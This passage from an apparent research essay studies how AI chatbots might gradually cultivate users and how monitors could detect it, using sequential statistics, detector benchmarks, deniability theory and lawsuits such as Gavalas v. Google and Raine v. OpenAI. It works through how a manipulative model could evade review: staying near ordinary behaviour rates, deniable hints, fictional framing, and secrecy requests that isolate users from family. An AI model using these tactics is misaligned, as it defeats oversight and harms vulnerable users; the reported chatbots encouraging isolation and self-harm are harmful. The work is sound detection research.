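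Wald's test assumes that cultivation either begins with the first message or never happens. If a chatbot starts later, the earlier ordinary messages count in its favour. Each of them subtracts 0.0097 nats on average, so 1,000 ordinary messages would put the sum at about −9.7, and it would take some 800 cultivating messages just to get back to zero. (The test would quite possibly have cleared the conversation by then.) A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which engineers use to detect when a machine drifts out of adjustment, avoids this by never letting the sum fall below zero:

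sumₜ = max(0, sumₜ₋₁ + log LRₜ)

The drawback is that every ordinary user will eventually set it off. At a threshold of 11.5 nats, this takes at least 100,000 messages on average. That is more than 13 years for one user at 20 messages a day, but a company with millions of users would get false alarms every day.

### What breaks the sum

Messages in a conversation are rarely independent. When Martin talks about his divorce, the chatbot may take his side five times in a row because of the subject. Suppose messages come in blocks of five, and either all five show the sign or none do. Then 955 messages contain only 191 independent pieces of evidence, which add up to 2.3 nats, and the true odds are about 1 in 10,000. A detector that treats the messages as independent would report even odds. It would also raise many more false alarms than its threshold implies, because it would add 13.9 nats for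 a single evening of 20 sympathetic messages.

A company can reduce this problem by counting each evening, or each topic, as one observation, but then it needs a much longer history, and that history may be broken up. If the sum restarts with every new chat, a 20-message chat provides about 0.24 nats, and 17 of the 20 messages would have to show the sign to reach the threshold. If the user deletes his chats and the company erases them after 30 days, a detector that needs the text can use at most 600 messages, which provide 7.2 nats and bring the odds to about 1 in 72.

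The company could keep the running sum after erasing the text, since it is a single number. In its published retention periods, Anthropic mentions stored scores only for chats its systems have flagged. A reasonable objection to storing scores for unflagged chats too is that the company would then hold a permanent suspicion score for millions of people who had done nothing wrong and whose chatbot probably hadn't either.

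More messages don't help distinguish cultivated users from some ordinary ones. Suppose 1% of users come to the chatbot for companionship, and it also takes their side in 6% of its messages, but without trying to cultivate them. Each message then has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 between cultivation and companionship, so it adds no evidence for either. A long enough history would separate both groups from everyone else, but only about 1 in 1,000 of the users singled out would be cultivated, whether the history held 1,000 messages or 10,000. A detector that didn't account for companion users would eventually assign each of them a probability of cultivation close to 1.

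The only solution is to find a sign that doesn't also appear in the companion users' conversations. Emotional pressure would be a poor choice on companion apps, because many of the apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested responded to a goodbye with guilt or an enticement to stay. Questions from the chatbot about what the user owns, controls or has access to might be a better sign, especially when they are unrelated to what the user came for.

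### What it costs to look ordinary

A cultivating chatbot could also take the user's side less often. If it did so in 4.5% of its messages instead of 6%, the average message would supply 0.0034 nats of evidence, and a monitor would need about 3,400 messages to reach even odds, or 171 days at 20 a day. Halving the excess over the ordinary rate cuts the evidence per message to a little over a quarter of what it was, because for small differences the evidence grows roughly with the square of the excess.

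But the behaviour is presumably there because it wins trust, and at 4.5% the chatbot gains only half as much extra trust per message as at 6%. At 3%, the ordinary rate, this sign provides no evidence, but the chatbot also gains no extra trust. Staying closer to the ordinary rate limits how fast the chatbot can win trust more than how much it can win in total. At 6% it takes the user's side about 29 extra times before the odds are even, and at 4.5% about 51 extra times, spread over almost six months. A company that keeps only a few weeks of history would lose most of the evidence against the slower chatbot.

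All this is reassuring only if a model has to depart from ordinary behaviour to win someone over, and it may not have to. Ordinary chatbots are already warm, attentive and inclined to agree, and some users depend on them. The model in Gressel and colleagues' experiment followed a manipulative agenda, but volunteers praised it mainly for listening well and being positive, which ordinary chatbots also do. Nobody has measured how far its messages departed from ordinary friendliness. If they barely did, a cultivating model could get most of what it needs without behaving this way more often than ordinary chatbots do, and nearly all the evidence would have to come from the request.

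A scam operation can keep even the request from the model's provider, because a senior colleague takes over the conversation with the victim when it is time to ask. A chatbot that cultivates its own user has no such colleague, so if it stays in the logged conversation, it has to make its request there.

### Reading messages singly or together

Few real detectors add up likelihood ratios. The simplest alternative is to score each message alone and flag the conversation if any message scores above a threshold, as in the romance-baiting test. The longer a harmless conversation is, the more likely this method is to flag it. If a filter has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless message, independently, it would flag 95% of harmless conversations with 300 messages.

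In *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared this method with reading the whole conversation at once. They ran several detectors both ways on 2,400 conversations, in about half of which a user tried to manipulate a model into doing something forbidden. Their own detector, BAGEL, averages the scores of one or more small classifiers.

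| Detector | Attacks missed, whole conversation | Attacks missed, message by message | False alarms, whole conversation | False alarms, message by message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAGEL, 1 classifier | 23.2% | 11.7% | 59.3% | 86.2% |
| BAGEL, 5 classifiers | 10.6% | 5.4% | 74.8% | 89.4% |
| BAGEL, 9 classifiers | 15.5% | 18.0% | 50.8% | 59.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 88.6% | 70.9% | 6.2% | 23.9% |
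| ShieldGemma (Google) | 83.5% | 77.5% | 10.0% | 19.6% |

Reading message by message raised more false alarms in every row and missed fewer attacks in all but one, as one would expect when each conversation has more chances to trip the filter. On F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, reading the whole conversation did better for BAGEL, but reading message by message did better for the other two. These results don't clearly favor reading conversations whole. However, the test put that method at a disadvantage because BAGEL had trained only on single prompts, and its classifiers can take in only 512 tokens (a few hundred words), so Hassan and colleagues had to cut the longer conversations short.

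A detector that trains on whole conversations can do much better. Hu and colleagues, who work for the security company Zscaler, turned each message into a vector and compared ways of combining the vectors, using 14,038 conversations. When they averaged the vectors, which dilutes a few revealing messages among many bland ones, the detector missed 24.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of safe conversations. When a second network learned which messages to weigh and how they relate to one another, the detector missed 7.9% and wrongly flagged 2.8%. Both versions used the same type of encoder to read the individual messages, so the improvement came from how the detector combined the vectors.

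The company sells security products and its own researchers assembled the benchmark, so an independent test might find a smaller gap. The detector would also not suit Martin's case as it stands. It keeps only the most recent 24 turns, about an evening of chat. And because the user was the manipulator in its training data, it gave far more weight to the user's later messages in attacks than in safe conversations. The method of combining messages should carry over to cultivation, but the detector would need retraining on examples in which the model's messages are the suspicious ones.

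### HRGuard

*HRGuard* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) presents a detector that does keep a running total. It is meant for assistants that help a user manipulate a third person, for instance by planning messages to a lonely match on a dating site. Here too the manipulator is the user, but the manipulation involves dependence, isolation and secrecy, so it is much closer to cultivation than instructions for a forbidden task are.

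A judge model reads each turn in context and marks the risks it finds. Emotional manipulation earns 2 points, isolating someone from friends or family 3, moving the conversation to a private channel 3, and asking for money under cover of affection 5. A safe refusal subtracts 4. The total follows a rule much like CUSUM's:

totalₜ = max(0, 0.85 × totalₜ₋₁ + pointsₜ)

HRGuard intervenes when one turn scores at least 5, when the total reaches 6, or when the judge marks certain serious risks or combinations of risks, such as a private channel combined with isolation. Tan and colleagues chose these weights by hand, so the total can't be read as a likelihood ratio.

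The test of HRGuard used eight models and 1,000 dialogues of five turns each. In half of the dialogues the user wanted to manipulate someone, and in the other half a possible victim asked for help. Half of each group used indirect wording to make the user's intent less obvious. Without protection, the models gave harmful help in 79% of the manipulators' dialogues. A general instruction to be safe lowered this to 53%. HRGuard lowered it to 10% when it checked only the model's replies, and to none of 4,000 dialogues when it also checked the user's requests. The models gave protective help in about 86% of the victims' dialogues, with or without HRGuard. In a comparison on four of the models, three general-purpose filters that classified each turn separately left harmful help in about 27 to 40% of all dialogues, compared with about 2% for HRGuard.

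The running total seems to have contributed little to this result, so the result doesn't prove that adding up evidence works. HRGuard fired about equally often when Tan and colleagues let it use only the current turn's score, and it mostly fired by the second turn. By then the user had usually asked for something suspicious enough to trigger it on its own. The comparison with the general-purpose filters supports designing a detector to look specifically for manipulation in relationships and to read each turn in context.

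The results also depend on which model judges them. The figures above come from GPT-4o-mini, which found harmful help in about 41% of all unprotected dialogues, while a Qwen model found it in only 9%. Both models' ratings improved greatly with HRGuard, but a small Llama model rated the protected dialogues as more harmful than the unprotected ones. In the main tests, HRGuard was also given in advance the information about which users were manipulators. When Tan and colleagues withheld this information in tests on two models, HRGuard wrongly blocked 7.6% and 5.2% of the victims.

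With its current settings, HRGuard could not add up six weeks of weak signs. It keeps only 85% of the previous total at each turn, so a steady stream of points levels off at the average per turn divided by 0.15. Reaching a total of 6 therefore takes an average of 0.9 points per turn. If 6% of messages each earned 2 points for emotional manipulation, the total would average about 0.8, however long the conversation lasted. Keeping 85% is sensible for a five-turn dialogue, but a figure much closer to 100% would suit a longer one. The list of risks is more useful as it stands, since a judge could mark the same risks in a chatbot's messages to its own user.

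### Detecting groomers early

Groomers are people who win a child's trust online in order to abuse the child. Although the manipulator is a human rather than an AI, grooming is the closest thing to cultivation, in purpose and pace, for which researchers have built detectors. Most of the early detectors examined complete chats for use in court. In *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*, Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021) instead set the task of raising an alarm during the chat, as early and as accurately as possible.

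In their system, a language model classifies each sliding window of 50 messages as possible grooming or not. A second step raises an alarm when enough of the last 10 windows are flagged, and the threshold in the main tests was 5. This accumulates evidence crudely, and since successive windows share most of their messages, the 10 classifications are strongly correlated. The best of their three versions caught 96% of grooming segments, and 82% of its alarms were correct.

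The 82% would not hold on a real platform, where grooming is much rarer than in the test, in which about one in nine segments was grooming. The groomers in the 497 full chats were talking to adult volunteers who posed as children. Vogt and colleagues had only segments of innocent chats, not full-length ones, to compare them with, and did not consider the system ready for real use. The full grooming chats averaged about 2,075 messages, though their lengths varied enormously. If the groomer sent half of them, that is close to the 955 messages in the worked example, so real cases can be long enough for very weak signs to matter.

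Vogt and colleagues describe the opening phase, in which the groomer exchanges personal details and builds trust, as difficult to detect. *Can We Automate the Analysis of Online Child Sexual Exploitation Discourse?* (2022) reports that a model detecting rapport building in grooming chats, which is very close to this phase, scored an F1 of 61% on single messages and 81% on groups of five. Part of this gain may come from the change of unit, because a group of five is more likely to contain rapport building than a single message is. The improvement also appeared only for certain behaviours. Even so, a 20-point gain from four extra messages suggests that context helps most with friendliness that means little by itself.

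Training such a system takes a lot of labelling. The 2022 team took more than 600 hours to label 24 chat logs. Vogt and colleagues avoided this by labelling whole chats, but *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (2025) objects that such labels cannot show which messages were dangerous, so it labels individual turns instead. Adding up likelihood ratios also requires labelling, because somebody has to estimate how common each sign is in groomers' messages and in everyone else's.

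The gaming platform Roblox, whose users send about 6 billion chat messages a day, has run a system called Sentinel since late 2024. In a news story carried by Newsday, Roblox's safety chief, Matt Kaufman, said that the older filters read one or a few lines, which works for profanity, but that grooming becomes apparent "over a very long period of time". Roblox (2025) explains that Sentinel turns each message into a vector and compares it with two collections, one of ordinary chat and one of about 13,000 examples from confirmed cases of child endangerment. A message closer to the second collection gets a higher risk score, and Sentinel discards messages that resemble neither collection. "Where are you from?" would score as risky, but one such message isn't enough to send a user to human review.

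Sentinel combines the scores using skewness, which measures how far a few unusually high values stretch a distribution to one side. For example, suppose two invented users both have scores that average 0.10. One has scores close to 0.10 on every message, spread evenly around that value, so the skewness is about 0. The other has 95 messages at 0.05 and 5 at 1.05, which gives a skewness of 4.1. Roblox also corrects for volume, so that users don't look dangerous just because they send more messages.

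This works for catching groomers who hide a few risky messages among many harmless ones. It would not work for the chatbot in the worked example, whose messages are all mild and only slightly more often partisan than usual. If each message counts as 1 with the sign and 0 without it, the skewness is about 5.5 for an ordinary chatbot and 3.7 for the cultivating one. The cultivating chatbot would look safer because doubling the rate makes the sign less rare, which lowers the skewness. A company that wanted to catch both patterns would also have to compute a sum.

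Roblox says that Sentinel helped its staff submit about 1,200 reports of potential child exploitation to the US clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2025, and that 35% of the cases it detected came from this proactive approach. Roblox published these figures while it was facing lawsuits over child safety, as The Star's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators* (2025) reports. Roblox does not say how many users Sentinel flagged wrongly or how many groomers it missed. Still, the reports to the clearing house suggest that accumulating weak signs can find real cases at a very large scale, provided that trained people investigate what the software flags.

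Sentinel depends on its 13,000 confirmed examples, and a company looking for cultivation by its own chatbot has none. The company could fill the second collection with simulated dialogues, like those Gressel and colleagues used to test the filters. The detector would then find cultivation that resembles the simulated dialogues, but nobody knows how closely a real case would resemble them.

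## Framing that can be denied: fiction, hints and expressions of care

A detector that adds up signs still has to interpret each message, and some messages have two meanings. Deniable framing is wording with an innocent reading that the speaker can fall back on when challenged. It works only if the innocent reading makes sense in context and the challenger can't rule it out. In theory a speaker can always deny having meant what the listener inferred, but *Communication and deniability* points out that some denials are far more credible than others.

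Deniable framing is defined by its wording, so a model can produce it without intending to. The model also doesn't have to deny anything itself, because few people will confront a chatbot about what it meant. In practice, a reviewer who finds an odd message assumes an innocent explanation ("this is probably role-play") and moves on.

### The driver and the police officer

*The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) gives the standard account of why people hint. In its example, a police officer stops a driver for running a red light. The driver would like to offer a bribe but doesn't know whether the officer is honest. He can say nothing, offer the money openly, or hint by asking whether there is some way to take care of the ticket here.

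Suppose the bribe is $50, the ticket is $200, an arrest for bribery would cost the driver $5,000, and 80% of officers are honest.

| Driver's choice | Dishonest officer (20%) | Honest officer (80%) | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say nothing | Ticket, $200 | Ticket, $200 | $200 |
| Offer the bribe openly | Goes free for $50 | Arrest, $5,000 | $4,010 |
| Hint | Goes free for $50 | Ticket, $200 | $170 |

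The hint is the cheapest option. An open offer would be cheaper than silence only if fewer than about 3% of officers were honest, which is (200 − 50)/(5,000 − 50).

All this depends on the bottom row, where dishonest officers act on the hint and honest ones let it pass. Pinker and colleagues show that if an officer's chance of acting rises linearly with the directness of the remark, and equally for both kinds of officer, hinting is never the best choice. The driver should either keep quiet or make the offer outright, depending on how many officers are honest. Hinting is the better choice when dishonest officers act on vaguer remarks than honest ones do. Pinker and colleagues think this is realistic because some innocent drivers say the same things, so an honest officer who makes an arrest over a hint may lose the case and face a charge of false arrest. Innocent people who use the same words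 protect the hint by keeping its likelihood ratio low.

A hint has to protect the driver very well when the penalty is large. If dishonest officers miss the hint 30% of the time, hinting leaves the driver worse off on average than silence once honest officers arrest more than about 1 in 180 drivers who hint.

### Not knowing and not being able to act

The honest officer in this example understands that the driver is offering a bribe, but he can't prove it. *Non-Epistemic Deniability* responds to the philosophers Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou, who reserve "deniability" for cases where the audience can't reasonably draw the conclusion. The driver mostly has what they call untouchability, which means that the audience can draw the conclusion but would be unwise to act on it.

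*Non-Epistemic Deniability* argues that deniability can also be social, in which case everyone may know what the speaker did but a norm forbids them to retaliate. A company that permits violent or romantic fiction creates a similar situation, because a reviewer may suspect that a story is harming a user but find no rule that it breaks.

If a company's reviewers can't tell what a deniable message means, they need more context. If they can tell but their rules stop them from acting, the company can change the rules. It doesn't need proof beyond reasonable doubt to review a conversation again or to test how the same model behaves in similar ones.

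Schlombs's *Is Speaker-Meaning without Common Ground Uptake Possible?* summarises the philosopher Elisabeth Camp's influential account of insinuation. On this account, the speaker means what she insinuates but keeps it out of the common ground, which is what the people in a conversation openly treat as settled between them. Schlombs finds this puzzling because the speaker has to want the listener to believe something while wanting both of them to act as if it had never come up. Two people can manage this if both prefer it that way. But a reviewer who reads their log later hasn't agreed to ignore the hint and can treat it as a request.

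### One message, two readers

The driver speaks to one officer without knowing whether he is honest. A chatbot that cultivates a user knows roughly who its readers are, but the user and whoever monitors the log both read the same words. It needs the user to understand the message and the reviewer not to object. This is possible only if the user will act on a vaguer hint than the reviewer will, as a dishonest officer will act on a vaguer hint than an honest one.

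The opposite seems more likely. The dishonest officer wants money and is listening for an offer, but Martin likes the chatbot and has no reason to look for a second meaning, so he will probably take a hint at face value. The reviewer has been trained to look for second meanings, so a hint faint enough to get past her may well get past him too. Old friends can solve this problem by alluding to something only they know about, but nearly everything Martin and the chatbot share is in the log.

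The chatbot has one big advantage, which is that the reviewer may never read the message. A hint is worth sending if

u × V > r × C,

where u is the chance that the user understands and complies, V is the value of the favour, r is the chance that the company reads the message and objects, and C is the cost to the chatbot's aims if it does. C could be many times V, since a company that catches one such request might retrain the model or withdraw it for everyone.

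As an invented example, suppose a hint works on 30% of users, reviewers read 1 in 1,000 of the conversations that contain one, and they object to half of those they read. Then u/r is 0.3/0.0005, or 600, so the AI gains from hinting unless getting caught is more than 600 times as bad for it as the favour is good. An open request might work on 90% of users, but if software flags half of these requests and reviewers object to every one it flags, u/r is only 1.8. The hint is 1,000 times less likely to be caught than the open request. Reviewers' willingness to accept the innocent reading accounts for a factor of 2, and the software's failure to select the conversation accounts for a factor of 500. In this example, a company would gain much more by having a capable model read every conversation in context than by training its reviewers to be more suspicious, though it would get more false alarms.

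The chatbot can also avoid the two-reader problem by making a request that the user will act on even if he takes it at face value. If it asks Martin to rent a server as part of a game, he and the reviewer can both believe that it is a game, and Martin still rents the server.

### Stories, hypotheticals and concern

Different framings have different innocent explanations. Each of the invented messages below could appear, word for word, in a harmless conversation or a harmful one.

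**A story or game.** A chatbot running a spy adventure writes: "Your contact is waiting by the north gate. Go tonight, and go alone." This is harmless if the gate is in an imaginary city and the player only types that he goes there, but not if it is the gate of a warehouse 20 minutes from his home. The message is the same in both cases, so a reviewer has to check whether the place exists and whether the user is supposed to leave the house. Those checks aren't conclusive, because treasure hunts also send people to real places. But a treasure hunt normally uses public places, nothing bad happens if the player stays at home, and the organiser will answer truthfully if a player sincerely asks whether it is a game.

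The user's own words can have two readings as well. *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (Brittain, 2025) reports on the lawsuit over the death of a boy named Setzer, who talked to a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a "Game of Thrones" character. According to his mother's complaint, he took his life moments after telling the chatbot that he would "come home right now". That line is ordinary in a fantasy romance, so a detector that checks messages one at a time would have had no grounds to flag it.

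**A hypothetical question.** The chatbot asks Martin, "If a friend needed somewhere to keep some files for a while, is there a computer you could use?" This is a slightly clumsy way to help if he has just asked how to back up his job applications, but if he has been talking about his divorce, the chatbot is asking what he has access to. A reviewer can check whether the question relates to what he came for and whether the chatbot later uses his answer.

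Hypotheticals are the frame closest to the driver's hint, and like hints, they can come in a series. Pinker and colleagues imagine a driver who remarks on the beautiful morning, expresses admiration for officers who do their duty, and then asks about settling things on the spot, watching the officer's reaction at each step. The officer may remember little of this, but a chatbot's earlier questions stay in the log for as long as the company keeps it, so one explicit request can change how a reviewer reads all of them.

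**Concern for the user.** The chatbot writes, "You always sound worse after you talk to your brother. Maybe take a break from him this week." This could be sensible advice if the brother keeps threatening Martin over money. It is much more worrying if the brother has only asked why Martin spends every evening on his phone. Concern is probably the hardest frame to judge, because the chatbot needn't ask for anything unusual and may be right. A reviewer would learn more from where the advice steers the user over several weeks than from a single message. It is reassuring if the chatbot sometimes sends the user to a friend or a doctor. Advice that always leads back to the chatbot is harmful, even if it comes only from sycophancy.

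A lawsuit from November 2026 contains a possible real example, though its allegations are new and come from one side. According to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by lawyers for a 13-year-old girl, Google's chatbot Gemini diagnosed her with several severe psychological disorders over months and helped her plan her suicide, which she did not attempt. A diagnosis can sound like care, and a parent who saw one such message might have thought the chatbot was taking the girl seriously. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* quotes a Google spokesman as saying that the company has built its crisis-hotline protections into its AI search features.

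### Gavalas v. Google

The best-documented case in which a fictional frame may have led to real-world action also involves Gemini. On 4 March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google and its parent company Alphabet in federal court in San Jose, California, over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida. It was the first lawsuit of its kind against Google, according to CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*. The account of the chats below is an allegation from his complaint, as described by the press and other secondary sources.

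Jonathan began using Gemini in August 2025 for help with writing, shopping and travel plans. Within days the conversations resembled a romance. He bought Google's most expensive subscription, at $250 a month, and switched to the Gemini 2.5 Pro model. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* says the chatbot then began calling itself "Xia", claimed to be a fully sentient superintelligence, and addressed him as "my king". ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt* reports that the chatbot persuaded him he had been chosen to lead a war to free it from digital captivity. The chatbot also told him that he was under federal investigation and that his father was a "foreign intelligence asset".

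At the end of September, Gemini sent him on what the complaint calls missions. In the most dangerous one, he went armed with knives to an area near Miami International Airport to intercept a truck that he believed would be carrying a humanoid robot his "AI wife" could inhabit. IBTimes UK quotes Gemini as calling the place a "kill box" and telling him to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy the vehicle and leave no witnesses. No truck came. Gemini told him it had been forced to call off the mission because of "DHS surveillance" (by the US Department of Homeland Security) and gave him new objectives. On 1 October it began encouraging him to kill himself, and when he wrote that he was afraid to die, it described death as arriving somewhere they could be together. He died on 2 October.

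By then, Google's systems had put 38 "sensitive query" flags on the account, slightly more than one a day over the five weeks reported by the Miami Herald. According to the complaint, Google never restricted the account, even after Jonathan uploaded images of weapons and a video of himself crying and declaring his love for the chatbot.

Google expressed condolences and said that its models are not perfect but are designed not to encourage violence or self-harm. It also said that Gemini "clarified that it was AI" and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. If so, the referrals matter because they were attempts to get him help from outside the story. The clarification may have helped much less. In the story that the complaint describes, the chatbot was already a conscious AI married to him, so a reminder that it was an AI would not have contradicted anything he believed.

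On 15 May 2026, Google asked the court to dismiss the case. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports Google's argument that a chatbot's changing outputs are not a suitable target for product liability law. MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026) summarises the latest reported step, a reply brief in which Google argues that nobody can base an injury claim on a "hazard" found in words and ideas, and that the First Amendment protects the use of expressive tools like Gemini. A similar free-speech argument failed at an early stage of the Setzer case in 2025, when the judge said that Google and Character.AI had not explained why a language model's output counts as speech. If Google wins on these grounds, the court may never examine what the chats contained.

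### What the story did to detection

If the complaint is accurate, Google's software flagged the account 38 times despite the fictional framing. The failure came after these flags, as it did with the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account at OpenAI.

The fictional frame might still explain why nothing happened next. A reviewer who saw talk of secret agents, a captive AI and a robot in a truck could have taken it for role-play, as many similar conversations surely are. But perhaps no person looked at the flags, or Google considered the hotline referrals a sufficient response. We can't tell from the complaint which explanation is right, and only the first would mean that the fiction made detection harder. The flags may not have been about the missions. Their name suggests that they apply to what the user types, and they reportedly concerned self-harm and violence, so Jonathan's own messages could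 have triggered some or all of them.

The fictional framing affected Jonathan much more than it would have affected a reviewer. In the driver's case, both officers understand the hint. Here, according to the complaint, Jonathan took literally what an outsider would have recognised as science fiction. An outsider who read the conversation would still have had good reason to check on him, because a man who carries knives to an airport because of a story is in danger whether or not the chatbot intended anything.

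Role-play better explains several details that look like a plan. Gemini allegedly turned Jonathan against his father, told him to leave no witnesses, and had an explanation ready when the truck failed to appear. Treacherous relatives and aborted missions are common in conspiracy thrillers. A human who did these things would seem to be manipulating him on purpose, but it is hard to say what the purpose would have been. There was no truck for him to capture, so the mission could not have given the model anything, and encouraging a devoted helper to kill himself makes little sense for a cultivator who still has a use for him.

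There is even less sign that the model was avoiding Google's monitors. It wrote about a "kill box" in a logged conversation, and the surveillance it mentioned was by federal agents in the plot. Joel Gavalas doesn't claim that the model had aims of its own either. He argues that Google designed Gemini to "never break character" and to increase engagement through emotional dependency. Such design choices are among the rival explanations for most behaviour of this kind.

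Indirect wording would be weak evidence of intent even in a less chaotic case. Monaco, in *Insinuations, Indirect Speech Acts, and Deniability*, lists politeness among the reasons people insinuate things, alongside avoiding responsibility and pursuing their own interests. A chatbot that has learned from human writing will pick up both polite and strategic indirectness. Gavalas v. Google is therefore good evidence, if the allegations hold up, that a fictional frame can accompany real and dangerous action, but very weak evidence that a model would choose such a frame to deceive a reviewer.

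### Where the innocent reading runs out

In *Just saying, just kidding*, Camp argues that speaking indirectly gives a speaker significant but not complete protection, both in everyday conversation and in law. A speaker is still liable for what she could expect a reasonable hearer to understand in that context, whatever she later says she meant. This standard suits chatbots well because a reviewer can apply it without first deciding whether a model has intentions.

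Repeated hints are harder to excuse when they are seen together. One hypothetical question about Martin's computer means almost nothing. If the chatbot also asks, on different evenings, about his bank card and about who else can see his account, an innocent explanation has to account for all three questions. Repetition is much less of a problem for fiction, because a spy game explains the hundredth secret message as well as the first.

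The claim that a conversation is fiction becomes harder to defend when the chatbot tells the user to do something in the physical world, because a story about a truck doesn't require the reader to go and meet one. If the chatbot names a real place and time, a reviewer can look them up, and if the user goes there, people who know nothing about the story may see him. Events can also contradict the plot, as they did when no truck arrived near the airport.

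How much this helps depends on the act. Carrying knives to an airport has few innocent explanations, but people often rent servers for ordinary reasons. If the chatbot made its request to Martin as part of a game, a reviewer who noticed it could still ask why the game needed a real server rented in his name.

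## Asking users to keep the conversation secret

If Martin's chatbot asks him for a server and then says "Let's keep this between us", his brother is less likely to hear about the server. The company can still learn at least as much as before, because the new sentence is logged too. Asking a user to keep secrets from family and friends therefore doesn't help the AI get past conversation monitoring. It makes it harder for the people around the user to act as the second detector, since they might otherwise notice a change and ask about it.

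That detector is often weak even before a chatbot does anything to weaken it. *Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), given to the US Senate on behalf of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, states that about seven in ten teenagers report using AI chatbots, but only 37% of their parents know. Parents who do know may still not know what the chatbot writes.

A request for secrecy helps a cultivating chatbot most when the user's family is attentive and the company is not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company has a 5% chance of noticing the cultivation and the family, independently, has a 30% chance. The chance that neither notices is 0.95 × 0.70, or 66.5%. If the request cuts the family's chance to 10%, the chatbot is less likely to be caught unless the company's chance rises above about 26%. A company that mainly checks what users write, rather than what the chatbot writes, might hardly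 react to the request. If the family's chance was only 10% and the request cuts it to 3%, the request stops helping once the company's chance rises above about 12%.

The request can also backfire. A user who is asked to keep the conversation secret learns that there is something to hide, and he may mention it to the person the chatbot was trying to exclude.

### Four kinds of secrecy

Several things a chatbot might say sound like requests for secrecy, but they affect the family very differently.

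Privacy advice keeps information from strangers. When the chatbot tells Martin to remove his bank details from a chat before he posts it online, he can still tell his brother everything.

In exclusive intimacy, the AI presents the conversation as something only it and Martin share: "I like that these evenings are just ours." The AI isn't asking Martin to do anything, and he wouldn't be breaking a promise by telling his brother, but he may still feel that telling him would spoil the intimacy.

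A chatbot can also discourage the user from confiding in a particular person by giving a reason that sounds considerate, such as "Your brother will only worry. I'd leave him out of this."

Finally, the chatbot can supply a cover story: "If he asks about the charge, say it's hosting for your portfolio." This does the most damage to the second detector because a brother who gets no answer may keep asking, while a false answer gives him a reason to stop.

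### Secrets that do no harm

This order roughly reflects how much each kind hides, but some harmless cases show that it is a poor guide to whether the hiding is wrong.

| Case | What a chatbot might advise | Who gains from the secrecy | Who can still know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A victim of abuse plans to leave | Don't alert your partner, and have an ordinary reason ready for going out | The victim | A helpline, a friend, the police |
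| An employee finds fraud at work | Don't discuss it with colleagues yet | The employee and the public | A lawyer, a regulator |
| A surprise party | Tell her you're just going out for dinner | The guest of honour | Every other guest, and soon the guest of honour |
| A teenager isn't ready to come out | You don't have to tell your parents until you want to | The teenager | A friend, a counsellor, a relative he trusts |
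| Martin's server | Leave your brother out of it, and say it's for your portfolio | The chatbot | Nobody |

Two of the harmless cases involve a cover story, so even the strongest kind of secrecy doesn't prove bad intent. Martin's case differs from the others in the last two columns, because the secrecy doesn't serve him and leaves him no trusted third party who could tell him something is wrong.

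Reviewers can't easily judge from a log whose interest a secret serves. A cultivating chatbot would say that it was protecting Martin, and he would probably agree. They can more easily check whether the user is still free to confide in someone else. A good adviser who tells a victim not to alert her partner will also help her find somebody she can tell, and will be glad if she suggests someone herself. But that person has to be able to hear about the chatbot's involvement too. If the chatbot encourages Martin to talk to a friend about his divorce but to leave out the server, the friend can't protect him.

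The content of the secret is another clue. In the harmless cases, the secret is a party, a crime or something about the user's own life, and he could show the whole chat to someone he trusts without defeating the purpose of the secrecy. In Martin's case, the secret is what the chatbot asked him to do. This clue isn't conclusive, since a victim whose partner searches her phone has good reason to hide the chat itself, though only from her partner.

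### Raine v. OpenAI

The real case that comes closest to a request for secrecy is a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who took his own life on 11 April 2025. He began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for homework. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* describes the chats, but his parents' lawyers wrote it and chose the passages.

According to the complaint, Adam described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health on 27 March. ChatGPT replied that for now it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. Minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and suggested making their conversation the first place where someone really saw him. It then offered to think through who might be safest to tell, or to keep it "just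 here, just us".

On its own, "just us" expresses exclusive intimacy, and it follows an offer to find someone he could talk to. The two replies before it seem worse. One discouraged him from confiding in his mother, and the other talked him out of a signal he had come up with himself. A good counsellor might also tell a teenager not to confide in a particular parent, if that parent were dangerous. But the counsellor would quickly find another adult, and would not present telling nobody as an equally good option when the teenager's life was at risk.

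Adam had already tried to get his mother to notice. The complaint says that three days earlier, he asked ChatGPT whether anyone would notice an injury, and ChatGPT suggested a way to cover it. He later told ChatGPT that he had deliberately tried to show his mother the injury and that she had said nothing. The second detector did not require his family to suspect anything, because Adam was trying to alert them.

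Sycophancy can explain some of what ChatGPT wrote. In another chat, Adam wrote that his brother was friends only with what Adam showed him, according to transcripts the family gave to Tuquero (2025), a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. ChatGPT replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". The reply sounds like an attempt to come between them, but it repeated Adam's own thought with more feeling.

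Sycophancy explains the exchange of 27 March less well. Adam said he wanted someone to stop him, so a model that simply agreed with him would have encouraged him to let his family know. The complaint suggests another cause, alleging that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed the model to give users who discuss suicide a space to feel heard, and never to quit the conversation. A model with that instruction could easily offer the conversation as the safe place. It may also have been trying, clumsily, to get him to put something dangerous away. Neither explanation involves a hidden aim, and there is no sign that the model was trying to get a favour from him.

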